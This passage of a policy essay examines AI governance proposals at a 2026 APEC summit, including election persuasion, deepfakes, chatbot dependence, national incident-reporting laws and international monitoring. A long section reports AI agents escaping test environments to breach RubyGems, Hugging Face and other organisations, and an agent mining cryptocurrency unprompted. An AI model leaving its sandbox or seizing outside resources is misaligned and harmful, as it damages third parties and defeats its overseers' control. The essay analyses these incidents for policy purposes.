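Neither experiment measured votes. The researchers paid people to hold a political conversation, and most voters would not choose to spend ten minutes arguing with a machine that opposes their candidate. During a real campaign, voters would also hear from the other side, from friends and from journalists. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments on campaigning and estimated that its average effect on voters' choice of candidate in American general elections was zero.

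The number of votes chatbots could shift depends heavily on how many voters they reach. Poilievre's party won about eight million votes in 2025. As a rough estimate, if chatbots had held such conversations with one in a hundred of those voters, and one in ten of them had then switched, about 8,000 votes would have moved nationwide. This would not have changed who won nationally, but the Quebec seat of Terrebonne was decided by a single vote after a recount. Chatbots also now reach far more people than any campaign's volunteers do. A company that quietly made a popular assistant favour one party could reach a large share of the electorate, including people who had asked it for help with something else. No experiment has measured how that would affect an election.

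OpenAI's account of two foreign campaigns in October 2026 provides evidence of how AI has actually been used. According to The Record, the company banned accounts behind a Russian operation that ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know who was behind it. The operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that they presented as leaks. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them publicly. An Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. Its AI-written social media comments seemed to attract little attention.

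The Russian campaign succeeded in forcing governments to respond, but OpenAI did not show that either operation changed a vote. The company could see only what people did with its own service, and it has an interest in publicising the campaigns it stops. A more careful operator could run an open model on private computers and never appear in such a report. Both campaigns also relied on older methods, such as front organisations and friendly news outlets, and used AI to reduce the cost of writing.

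Foreign propagandists can also spread their messages without AI. During the 2025 Canadian election, the government's election security task force found that a WeChat account linked to the Chinese Communist Party had spread stories about Carney, some of them flattering, and that other accounts had amplified them in coordination. The posts received between one and three million views. Officials judged that the election remained free and fair.

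A worldwide agreement would be a poor way to stop these campaigns, even though they cross borders. Russia and Iran have both joined China's new AI organisation, so the governments under suspicion would help write its rules. Canada would probably gain more from cooperating with countries that suffer the same attacks. It already runs the secretariat of the G7's Rapid Response Mechanism, through which members have shared information about foreign interference since 2018. National election law is enough to deal with a domestic party that uses deceptive chatbots, provided someone can find out who is paying for them.

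### Human dignity

Carney did not define human dignity in his reported remarks, and EconoTimes and Euronews repeat the phrase without explaining it. He most likely took it from his conversation with Pope Leo XIV on 29 May 2026, a few days after the Pope published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a major teaching document) about AI. In Catholic teaching, every person has the same worth whatever they can do or earn, and others must not treat them merely as a means. The Canadian Press' *Carney discussed artificial intelligence with Pope Leo* (2026) quotes Carney's office as saying that AI must serve humanity, "beginning with the protection of the individual". The Holy See Press Office's *Telephone conversation of the Holy Father with the Prime Minister of Canada* (2026) describes the subject of the call as an ethical and human-centred approach to AI.

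Carney gave some practical examples a week later, when he launched the national strategy. According to the transcript from the Prime Minister of Canada, he promised to protect Canadians' privacy against deepfakes and surveillance pricing, in which a company uses what it knows about a customer to decide how much to charge. Stan (2026) reports in *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety* that critics thought the strategy offered few definite means of enforcing such promises. Deepfakes are a good test of the idea because they can humiliate a person without causing injury or financial loss.

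To make a sexual deepfake, a user needs only an ordinary photograph, perhaps copied from a school website or social media account, and a program to alter it. The user may share the image with classmates, post it publicly or threaten to do so. Taking it down from one site doesn't remove copies elsewhere, and the victim may suffer even if everyone knows the picture is fake.

The largest known episode involved Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025 users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did so publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once unsuccessfully sued over earlier research, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that about three million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that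 appeared to show children. Its definition of sexualised images included people in swimwear, and it did not establish how many images showed real people who had not consented. Even if only a tenth of the sexualised images were abusive, that would be about 300,000.

Other evidence does not depend on that estimate. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts look at reported material directly, found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. UNICEF and its partners surveyed children in 11 countries and estimated in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children there had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. Children may misunderstand the question or be too ashamed to answer truthfully, so the true number could be lower or higher.

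National governments were able to do a good deal about Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia, both APEC members, blocked it in January 2026, and British, European and Canadian regulators opened or widened investigations. X had business in those countries and had to respond. Within about two weeks of the first public outcry, it restricted the editing of pictures of real people. A small anonymous website can ignore foreign governments, and its victims need police in another country to find the operator. Countries could help without a new AI institution, by making the same conduct a crime and answering each other's requests for evidence quickly.

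Dependence on chatbots is harder to measure. A person may start by asking a chatbot for advice, find it patient and always available, and gradually turn to it instead of friends. Companies that profit from longer conversations have a reason to encourage this. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of ChatGPT conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and showed more signs of dependence. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The features they did assign, such as voice instead of text, had small and mixed effects.

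OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share had conversations suggesting they might be planning suicide. With 800 million users at the time, each figure meant about 1.2 million people a week. The figures don't measure how many of these people the chatbot harmed. Some had probably been suicidal before they used it, and some may have lived because it sent them to a doctor. A randomised trial in which researchers ask heavy users to cut down would provide much better evidence, and a national health service could pay for one.

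National laws can usually regulate the companies behind popular chatbots, as Canada's Bill C-34 tries to do. Countries also disagree about what protecting dignity requires. One government may think adults have the right to a romantic relationship with a chatbot, while another bans it as degrading. A single world rule would force some countries to give up a reasonable choice, and an authoritarian government could cite dignity to justify suppressing satire of its leaders.

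### The balance between evidence and reach

Of the harms Carney mentioned or implied, sexual deepfakes have the strongest evidence. There are real victims, analysts have seen the images, and establishing that AI made them doesn't require a statistical model. The evidence that AI can persuade people is the next strongest. It comes from large randomised experiments in several countries, but AI's effect on elections remains unknown. The evidence on jobs shows that young people in some occupations are having trouble, but it is too weak to establish exactly how much of that AI has caused.

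Of the risks Carney named, an engineered disease most plainly crosses borders and has the least direct evidence. Waiting for better evidence would be a mistake, because the clearest evidence would be an epidemic. The argument for acting early rests on how many people could die and how fast the models are improving. Financial instability is the next most international risk, and supervisors can at least learn from past crises.

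This makes one of Carney's two suggestions, regularly sharing lessons from incidents, less useful for biological risks, which most need international help. Governments could fill a register with deepfakes and frauds within a week, but it would hopefully contain almost no biological incidents. For biology, they would have to share other information, such as test results for new models, failed attempts at misuse, and weaknesses like the one Microsoft's researchers reported before anyone exploited it.

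## How monitoring and incident sharing between countries could work

In Shenzhen, Carney named monitoring and incident sharing as starting points but did not say how either would work. A sharing scheme could begin with reports that officials already receive, because the European Union, California and China all require AI companies to report some failures. It would then need a way to pass a useful version of those reports to other governments, including rivals.

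### From a failure to a shared lesson

Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that develops common policy standards, defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. This includes harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. Members would learn of dangers only after harm had occurred if a scheme covered only incidents, but including every hazard would bring in so many reports of trivial chatbot errors that the important ones would be hard to find.

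A sensible compromise is to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes these from system flaws that have not yet led to any event. Reporting near misses is especially useful for the biological risks Carney named.

The next decision is who must report. A developer knows most about its model, but a hospital or bank that uses the model may see the harm first, and an employee may know about a failure that managers don't want to disclose. Wei and Heim note that the American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, from pilots to technicians. Between countries, it would be simplest for companies to report to their own government, which would then pass on what other countries need. Few Chinese companies would report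 directly to a foreign body without Beijing's permission, and American companies' lawyers would object for their own reasons.

A quick incident report will be incomplete, because in the first days nobody knows exactly what happened. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, suggest a simple notice when a full report would get in the way of stopping the harm, followed by a longer account. An international scheme could likewise send a warning within days, with just enough detail for others to check their own systems, and the analysis weeks later.

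Before passing a report on, the government would remove trade secrets, personal data and anything that would help an attacker. It might also remove the company's name, which would make companies more willing to report but prevent customers from learning which developer is careless. Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and punishment, since people who expect a fine avoid reporting voluntarily. Carney spoke of sharing lessons, so his scheme would fit learning, and national regulators could remain responsible for punishment.

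Analysts must then compare the reports, because a single failure may be bad luck, but the same failure at four companies suggests a common cause. They would publish advice and later check whether anyone had followed it. According to Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025), Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the European Commission, complained at a July 2025 panel that this last step was often missing. At the same event, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing called for shared thresholds and a warning system. That month, the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Action Plan also supported sharing information about threats, though Wei and Heim point out that it did not explain how this would work.

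### The reporting rules in force in late 2026

The OECD has already written a common form for reporting AI incidents. Its framework of February 2025 lists 29 pieces of information about an incident, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it, but it doesn't require anyone to report. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects incidents from news articles. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (OECD, 2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026) are separate entries, both with summaries written by AI, for what appear to be the same breaches at Anthropic. The monitor is useful for finding cases, but it misses incidents that journalists don't cover, and a government could not safely count its entries to learn whether AI was becoming more dangerous.

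Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have criticised the definition of a serious incident because many of its terms are vague or undefined. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds exact reporting deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also published a reporting template and said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

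California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

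China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to report illegal content, which includes some political speech. Its cybersecurity reporting measures, in force since November 2025, apply to all network operators but cover an AI failure only if it causes a serious enough security incident.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD common framework | Anyone, voluntarily | An AI incident or hazard | None |
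| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it, to the AI Office | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
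| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| China, generative AI measures | Service providers, to the relevant authorities | Illegal content | Promptly |
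| China, cybersecurity measures | Network operators, to cyberspace or sector authorities | Larger incidents, such as a leak of over 1 million people's data or direct losses above 5 million yuan | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |

China's deadlines are the shortest because it wrote those rules for network emergencies, in which an hour can matter. A report filed that quickly can warn officials but explain little. Differences in what must be reported are a greater obstacle to sharing than differences in deadlines. If a model deceived its developer without hurting anyone, California might require a report, while China's rules would probably not. If a chatbot criticised the Communist Party, only China would treat it as reportable, and Canada would not want to help analyse the failure. A shared list of reportable incidents would have to start with events that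 every member regards as harmful, such as attacks on hospitals or help with making a pathogen.

American reporting rules may become broader. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses California's definition but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would set the same deadline nationally, and three of its four reporting triggers would apply even if no harm had occurred.

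### The agents that left their test environments

Between April and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing or training environments and reached other organisations' computer systems. A sharing scheme could have shortened the delays in reporting these incidents.

The earliest incident at Anthropic dates from April, and nobody noticed it at the time. On 12 May RubyGems, a software distribution service, suspended new registrations for four days, and it removed more than 500 malicious files (The Brussels Times, *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, 2026). The public learned of OpenAI's part only in September, when outside researchers traced the activity to its agents (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed it and said the agents were trying to get internet access for harmless tasks.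 Thousands of its agents had also allegedly taken over a German website in May, which also became public in September (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026).

OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May but let the evaluation continue, missing a chance to stop before the most serious breach, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also describes several warning signs that the company failed to act on.

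In July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and data. The company detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It knew then that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified the models as its own. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI had not noticed the attack until after the FBI was notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). When The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had informed the American government, the FBI declined to comment and the White House had not replied by publication.

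Anthropic then began checking its own records on 23 July and stopped its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company notified its testing contractor and tried to contact the three affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's account, published on 30 July, explains what went wrong in some detail but does not mention telling a regulator.

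#### What the law required

California's law may not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. Nobody was hurt, so the breach could only fit the law's category for deception, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that it met all the conditions for that category, especially the one about catastrophic risk. They object that officials would often need the facts in a report to decide whether the law requires that report. Even a compulsory report needs little more than the date and a short summary. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the American policy institute IAPS, similarly complained that policymakers depended on what companies chose to disclose. It urged Congress to ask whether OpenAI had rules for informing victims and governments.

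European law was stronger but uncertain. The duty to report had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine general-purpose model developers until 2 August 2026, after the breaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, and notes that the company did inform the AI Office. The paper warns that the Act might not cover a similar future incident. Much of the activity came from a model that OpenAI used only for internal research, and the Act exempts research on models that a company has not yet put on the market.

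The other breaches raised questions about the requirement to report "without undue delay". OpenAI sent the Commission a report on the German website, but a spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that the Commission knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv added that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require one. If the code's five-day limit applied to Anthropic and ran from 24 July, its report was due by 29 July. The company may have sent one without mentioning it.

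The rules for other AI systems have a related gap. In September 2025 the Commission consulted on draft guidance for reporting incidents with high-risk AI systems (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). Critics writing for Tech Policy Press objected that the draft assumed a single agent failing once, while some of the most serious risks come from many systems interacting. The OpenAI breaches made their objection much stronger because they involved many agents working together.

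#### The European inquiries

The Commission's new powers let it demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, but the unit using those powers had only 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web. Both companies had volunteered documents about the breaches. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

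By early December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Lawyers dispute whether the research exemption protects the companies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

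In October, about three months after the companies' disclosures, the Commission was still asking whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. The Commission is a regulator with legal powers, and a government outside the EU without such powers would have found it even harder to get an answer.

#### What Canada and China would have learned

The Canadian and Chinese governments could read the July announcements on the companies' public websites. Under a sharing scheme that included near misses, OpenAI would have reported the escapes it saw in late May. The American government could then have sent all members a short warning that agents under test had reached the internet from an environment meant to be closed, and advised them to check for the same problem. Canadian and Chinese developers would have had about six weeks to inspect their own tests before the attack on Hugging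 Face.

Anthropic's response suggests that such a warning would have been useful. It started its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and within a day it found breaches going back to April that the two victims it reached had not noticed. If other developers had received the warning in May, they might have found similar problems or prevented some. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise the escapes as reportable. The company saw the signs and carried on, so it might not have reported them without a clear duty and a named person responsible for it.

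Canada could have expected more detail than China could. Arnold and Llerena explain that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU members share information with other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Canada could seek such an agreement and receive a version of what OpenAI told the EU. California's law names the federal government and other state bodies as possible recipients of incident reports, but not foreign governments.

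China would probably have received only a general warning, since the United States would not want to reveal what an unreleased American model could do. That warning would still have covered the most useful lessons. Anthropic concluded that companies must secure test environments as carefully as their other systems and monitor tests while they run. Neither lesson would help China overtake an American developer. OpenAI has since published its own long technical report, which weakens the argument that this incident should not be shared for reasons of secrecy.

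American companies could also have received information. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked it because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, an open model from a Chinese developer. Banks and hospitals everywhere need to know, before they are attacked, that such safeguards could block them too.

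### Aviation, nuclear power and finance

Airlines learned the danger of not sharing safety lessons in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning TWA's. In 1976 the American government opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect reports of such near misses, and it has since received more than two million.

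Pilots trusted the system because NASA ran it. Unlike the aviation regulator, NASA could not suspend their licences, and it removed names from reports. The regulator also agreed to waive penalties for most unintentional violations that a pilot reported within ten days. AI engineers have no licence to lose, so a similar waiver would do less to encourage them to report. They mainly fear being fired or sued for revealing secrets, and would need legal protection against that instead.

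Countries also cooperate on air crashes through the Chicago Convention of 1944. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country that built it may take part. The purpose is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. When a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators helped Chinese officials read the cockpit recorder. Three years later, China had still not published a final report. Rivals can therefore work together on an accident investigation even if one of them does not publish the findings.

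Learning from incidents is easier with aircraft than with AI. Thousands of aircraft share a design and fly for decades, so one repair can protect them all. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and the correction may not work on the next one. An AI scheme should probably concentrate on lessons about testing and security, which last longer than lessons about a particular model.

The nuclear industry learned a similar lesson. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered. Eighteen months later, much the same sequence led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Since the early 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's nuclear agency have run a system in which countries submit reports on unusual events at power plants. Participants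 can read one another's full reports, while the public receives periodic summaries. Wei and Heim note that the IAEA has separate systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. AI might also need separate channels for biology and cybersecurity, because fewer people should have access to the biology reports.

Nuclear operators share incident information because an accident anywhere can turn the public against reactors everywhere, and most of them don't compete for the same customers. After Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded an association whose members inspect one another's plants. Within five months of the accident, governments agreed on a treaty requiring early notice of accidents that could send radiation across borders. The Soviet Union had not disclosed the accident for two days, until Swedish instruments detected the fallout. An escaped AI agent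 leaves no radiation for a neighbouring country to detect, and even Hugging Face, which had a record of the attack, could not tell who was responsible. Unlike most nuclear operators, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so each might gain from the other's embarrassment.

The Financial Stability Board is the precedent Carney knows best. He did not compare it with AI governance in his reported remarks in Shenzhen, although he and Solomon had promoted a technology stability board. The Financial Stability Board cannot compel its members, but they review one another's progress and publish the results. Investors read those reviews and may doubt the banks of a country that falls behind. In April 2025 the board published a common format for financial firms to report cyberattacks and other operational failures, so that a bank operating in several countries does not have to describe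 the same event differently to each regulator. Governments could copy that format for AI more easily than the board itself.

The Financial Stability Board's members had strong reasons to cooperate because they had just lived through a financial crisis. Even so, when Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, the Swiss government set aside the plan it had prepared under the board's standards and arranged an emergency takeover. Governments have not lived through a comparable AI disaster, and most lack supervisors who could carry out an agreement. A technology stability board could still agree on reporting forms and tests, but it would have much more trouble getting its members to act on the results.

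### What governments can monitor

Monitoring could reveal dangers earlier than incident reports, which describe what has already gone wrong. Governments can monitor AI models, their effects or the computers that run them, and each kind of monitoring requires rival countries to disclose different information.

AI safety institutes test models by giving them difficult tasks and trying to defeat their safeguards. An international network of these institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including Canada, the United States, Britain and the EU but not China. The members ran joint tests in several languages and later tested AI agents, partly to learn how to make results comparable, since a model may pass or fail depending on how many attempts it gets. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name to emphasise measurement. Testers can learn what a model does under their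 conditions, but they may miss an ability that a more patient user would find. Most also have no right to examine an unreleased model.

Governments can test a rival's published models without asking. In September 2025 the American testing centre reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. China did not have to disclose anything for this test, because anyone could already download the model. Testing closed models together would require far more trust. The test questions can also be sensitive, since good questions about pathogens may reveal which knowledge is most dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concluded that shared protocols and research on verification were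 suitable subjects for cooperation. Two governments can agree on how to test for a danger, run the tests separately and exchange only the results they choose.

Tracking use and harms is the form of monitoring closest to incident sharing. Developers can look for fraud or weapons work in their customers' conversations, while police, hospitals and consumer agencies hear from victims. Governments could exchange monthly totals and descriptions of new methods without naming anyone. These reports would still miss people who run an open model on their own computers. Rival countries would reveal how common certain crimes were and perhaps how well their police detected them. This information might be embarrassing but would rarely be a military secret. The greater danger is to citizens, because a government that collected private conversations for safety could also use them to find its critics.

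Satellite photographs, electricity use and chip sales let governments estimate computing power from outside, but they do not show what the chips are computing. An observer who counted every chip at OpenAI in May would have learned nothing about the agents at RubyGems. A developer may also use far less computing power if it copies abilities from a stronger model.

Binding limits would therefore require closer inspection. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways for states to check compliance in large data centres. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If one method fails, another may still catch a violation. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test most of the necessary technology, and Baker and colleagues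 warn that governments could abuse it unless there are safeguards.

Rivals would also have to trust the equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in chips it sold there. Nvidia denied building any such back doors. Beijing would hardly accept an American monitoring chip after that, and Washington would be equally suspicious of a Chinese one. The two might develop the equipment together, but that would take years. Common testing methods and sharing information about harms are much more realistic for the kind of first step Carney suggested.

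### Concealment, exposed weaknesses and the lack of penalties

Opponents can argue that China would hide its own failures while reading about everyone else's, and the missing crash report gives them some support. But Chinese researchers do sometimes disclose failures. A team linked to Alibaba described in a technical paper how an agent in training had started mining cryptocurrency on the company's computers without being told to. Few officials would have looked for a safety warning in the middle of a paper about building agents, and a sharing scheme would have given the team a more suitable place to report it.

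A member can also benefit from honest reports even when others conceal theirs. A lesson that helps an American company secure its tests is just as useful whether or not a Chinese competitor has had the same accident. Governments could limit free riding by sending general warnings to everyone and fuller reports only to members that supply their own, but no one could conclude that a country that reported nothing was safe. Sharing incidents is therefore a poor way to check whether a rival is keeping a promise to hold back.

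The risk of exposing weaknesses is more serious. A report about an unfixed flaw can help an attacker, and a description of a successful attack may reveal what a secret model can do. Since 2021 China has required technology suppliers to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours of learning about them, and Western security researchers suspect that its intelligence services use some of them. A warning sent to a Chinese company about a flaw might therefore reach Chinese hackers before anyone fixed it.

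Reporting a flaw can help others exploit it. Software companies have partly solved this problem by telling the maker of a faulty product first and publishing the flaw after the maker has had time to fix it, often 90 days. An AI scheme could likewise share flaws with rivals only after they are fixed. This works less well for flaws in open models, because the developer cannot fix copies that others have downloaded. For biological misuse, members might have to report that a safeguard had failed without ever publishing how it failed.

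The last objection is that sharing without enforcement changes little. This is true of companies that profit from taking a risk, because they can ignore a warning. But sharing can still change what a company does if it didn't know it had a problem. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of its review without a foreign government having to threaten it. The European inquiries show that voluntary sharing isn't enough, because the documents both companies volunteered did not satisfy the AI Office, which had to use its legal powers to demand more.

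An international scheme could work without its own penalties if enough member countries imposed them under domestic law. Canada does not yet have a general requirement that AI developers report incidents. Carney could propose a law to create one and seek a confidentiality agreement with the EU without waiting for the United States or China.

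## Trump's refusal, Xi's offer and what the summit adopted

Trump addressed the APEC leaders on the morning of 19 November, the day after Carney's news conference. He and Carney had met on the 18th, though it is unclear whether they discussed AI. Trump told the leaders that the United States would oppose "globalist regulation" of AI, in the wording most reports give. Xi wanted the United States and China to coordinate on safety. The text that all 21 members adopted that day included neither of Carney's suggestions.

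### Trump's speech

Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes Trump as saying of AI that "we have to watch it" and "cherish it". He called it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", and said the United States would not let that happen.

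SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Trump had signed an order in September making the name official, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (2026). The name can cause confusion because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people at nearly everything. Some of them want governments to ban or delay such a system while leaving today's AI alone. Trump uses the term for all AI, including spam filters, so a promise to protect SI from control covers both today's AI and the future systems those researchers want to stop or delay.

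Trump also called AI the biggest technological change since the industrial revolution and said he was proud that the United States led the world in it, according to Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). Much of his speech was about the American economy. He boasted of trillions of dollars in new investment and expected to sign more trade agreements soon, Castillo and Kurtenbach reported for the Associated Press in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026).

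In his quoted remarks, he did not name the bad elements or say who should manage them. Hürriyet Daily News lists several that worry both Washington and Beijing, including attacks on infrastructure, help with bioweapons and AI agents that get out of control. It adds that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government portal. Australia belongs to APEC, so at least one member government had already been harmed by the failure of an American company's AI. American law alone could not have given Australian officials a right to know what went wrong.

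### "Globalist" or "robust"

Reports disagree about one word in Trump's refusal. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on notes shared by the White House press pool, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) also uses "robust".

He almost certainly said "globalist". The Associated Press and Hürriyet Daily News quote that word, and Anadolu Agency's Turkish version has its equivalent. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) also has it and credits CBS News. Vesti quotes the Russian news agency TASS, which translated the phrase as "worldwide regulation". That would be an understandable translation of "globalist" but a very strange one of "robust". Pool reporters type quickly in noisy rooms, and one misheard word can spread to every outlet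 that uses their notes. "Globalist" also fits the policy that Kratsios set out in New Delhi in February, when he rejected global governance of AI but accepted American rules for particular uses.

By saying "globalist", Trump ruled out a treaty or a world body with power over American companies but left American legislators free to regulate them. If he had said "robust" instead, he would have been announcing opposition to strict AI laws anywhere, including at home. Congress would then have had reason to expect a veto of the FRONTIER Act, the incident-reporting bill, but a weak international agreement might have been acceptable.

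It is harder to say whether Trump's refusal covers a voluntary arrangement, such as a shared list of AI accidents. "Globalist" is a term of abuse for people who put international institutions above their own country, and it has no precise legal meaning. A scheme in which each government decides what to report gives no foreign official any power, so it need not be globalist or regulation. But Trump also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology, and an official who disliked incident sharing could call it a first step towards control. A supporter could reply that Trump had just told 20 other economies to watch AI carefully.

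Headline writers left out most of this. ABC News' *Trump teases meeting with Putin and Xi, rejects AI regulation* (2026) has no adjective. IANS was more careful, and noted that in the quoted remarks Trump did not identify a new executive action, a legislative proposal or a rule he meant to withdraw.

Trump has often argued that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, but his government already makes AI rules for people in other countries. Business Standard reports that, days before the speech, the Trump administration moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips and servers. A data-centre owner outside the United States would have to turn away a legal customer because of a decision in Washington.

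American officials can reply that export controls cover American technology, which the United States may sell on whatever terms it likes, and involve no shared institution. This difference is real and explains how Trump can hold both positions. It also explains why his objection will not persuade many other governments, which are already subject to AI rules that Americans wrote.

### Xi's case for growth and his offer on safety

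Xi talked about AI mainly as a source of growth when he addressed the whole membership. On 18 November he told business executives that China would cut tariffs, open its market further and reform its "rules, regulation, and standards", according to *China's Xi and other Asian leaders say Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade* (Kurtenbach and Castillo, 2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought the message was that China wanted to be seen as a partner in technology, in contrast to a more restrictive Washington. Chen noted that Xi had not mentioned the United States, export controls or Nvidia directly.

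That contrast is weaker because Beijing had proposed its own AI export controls a month earlier, though with generous exemptions. A buyer in Indonesia or Peru might still find it easier to get AI from China, especially open models.

Xi chaired the leaders' meeting the next day. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he described APEC's founding as the start of a journey towards an Asia-Pacific community. IANS reports that he called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth", and asked members to use AI to upgrade their industries and improve the flow of data across borders. American companies have wanted freer data flows for years, but Xi's own government allows them only in part. Since 2022, China has required security reviews before companies send some kinds of data abroad, though it relaxed the rules in 2024.

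He also promised $20 million for APEC cooperation and for new institutions dealing with digital technology, data flows, clean energy and small businesses. The money is useful to APEC, which runs mostly on workshops and small projects, but it is only a little more than half of the C$50 million that Canada's June strategy gave to a single domestic institute. IANS does not list AI safety among the fields covered.

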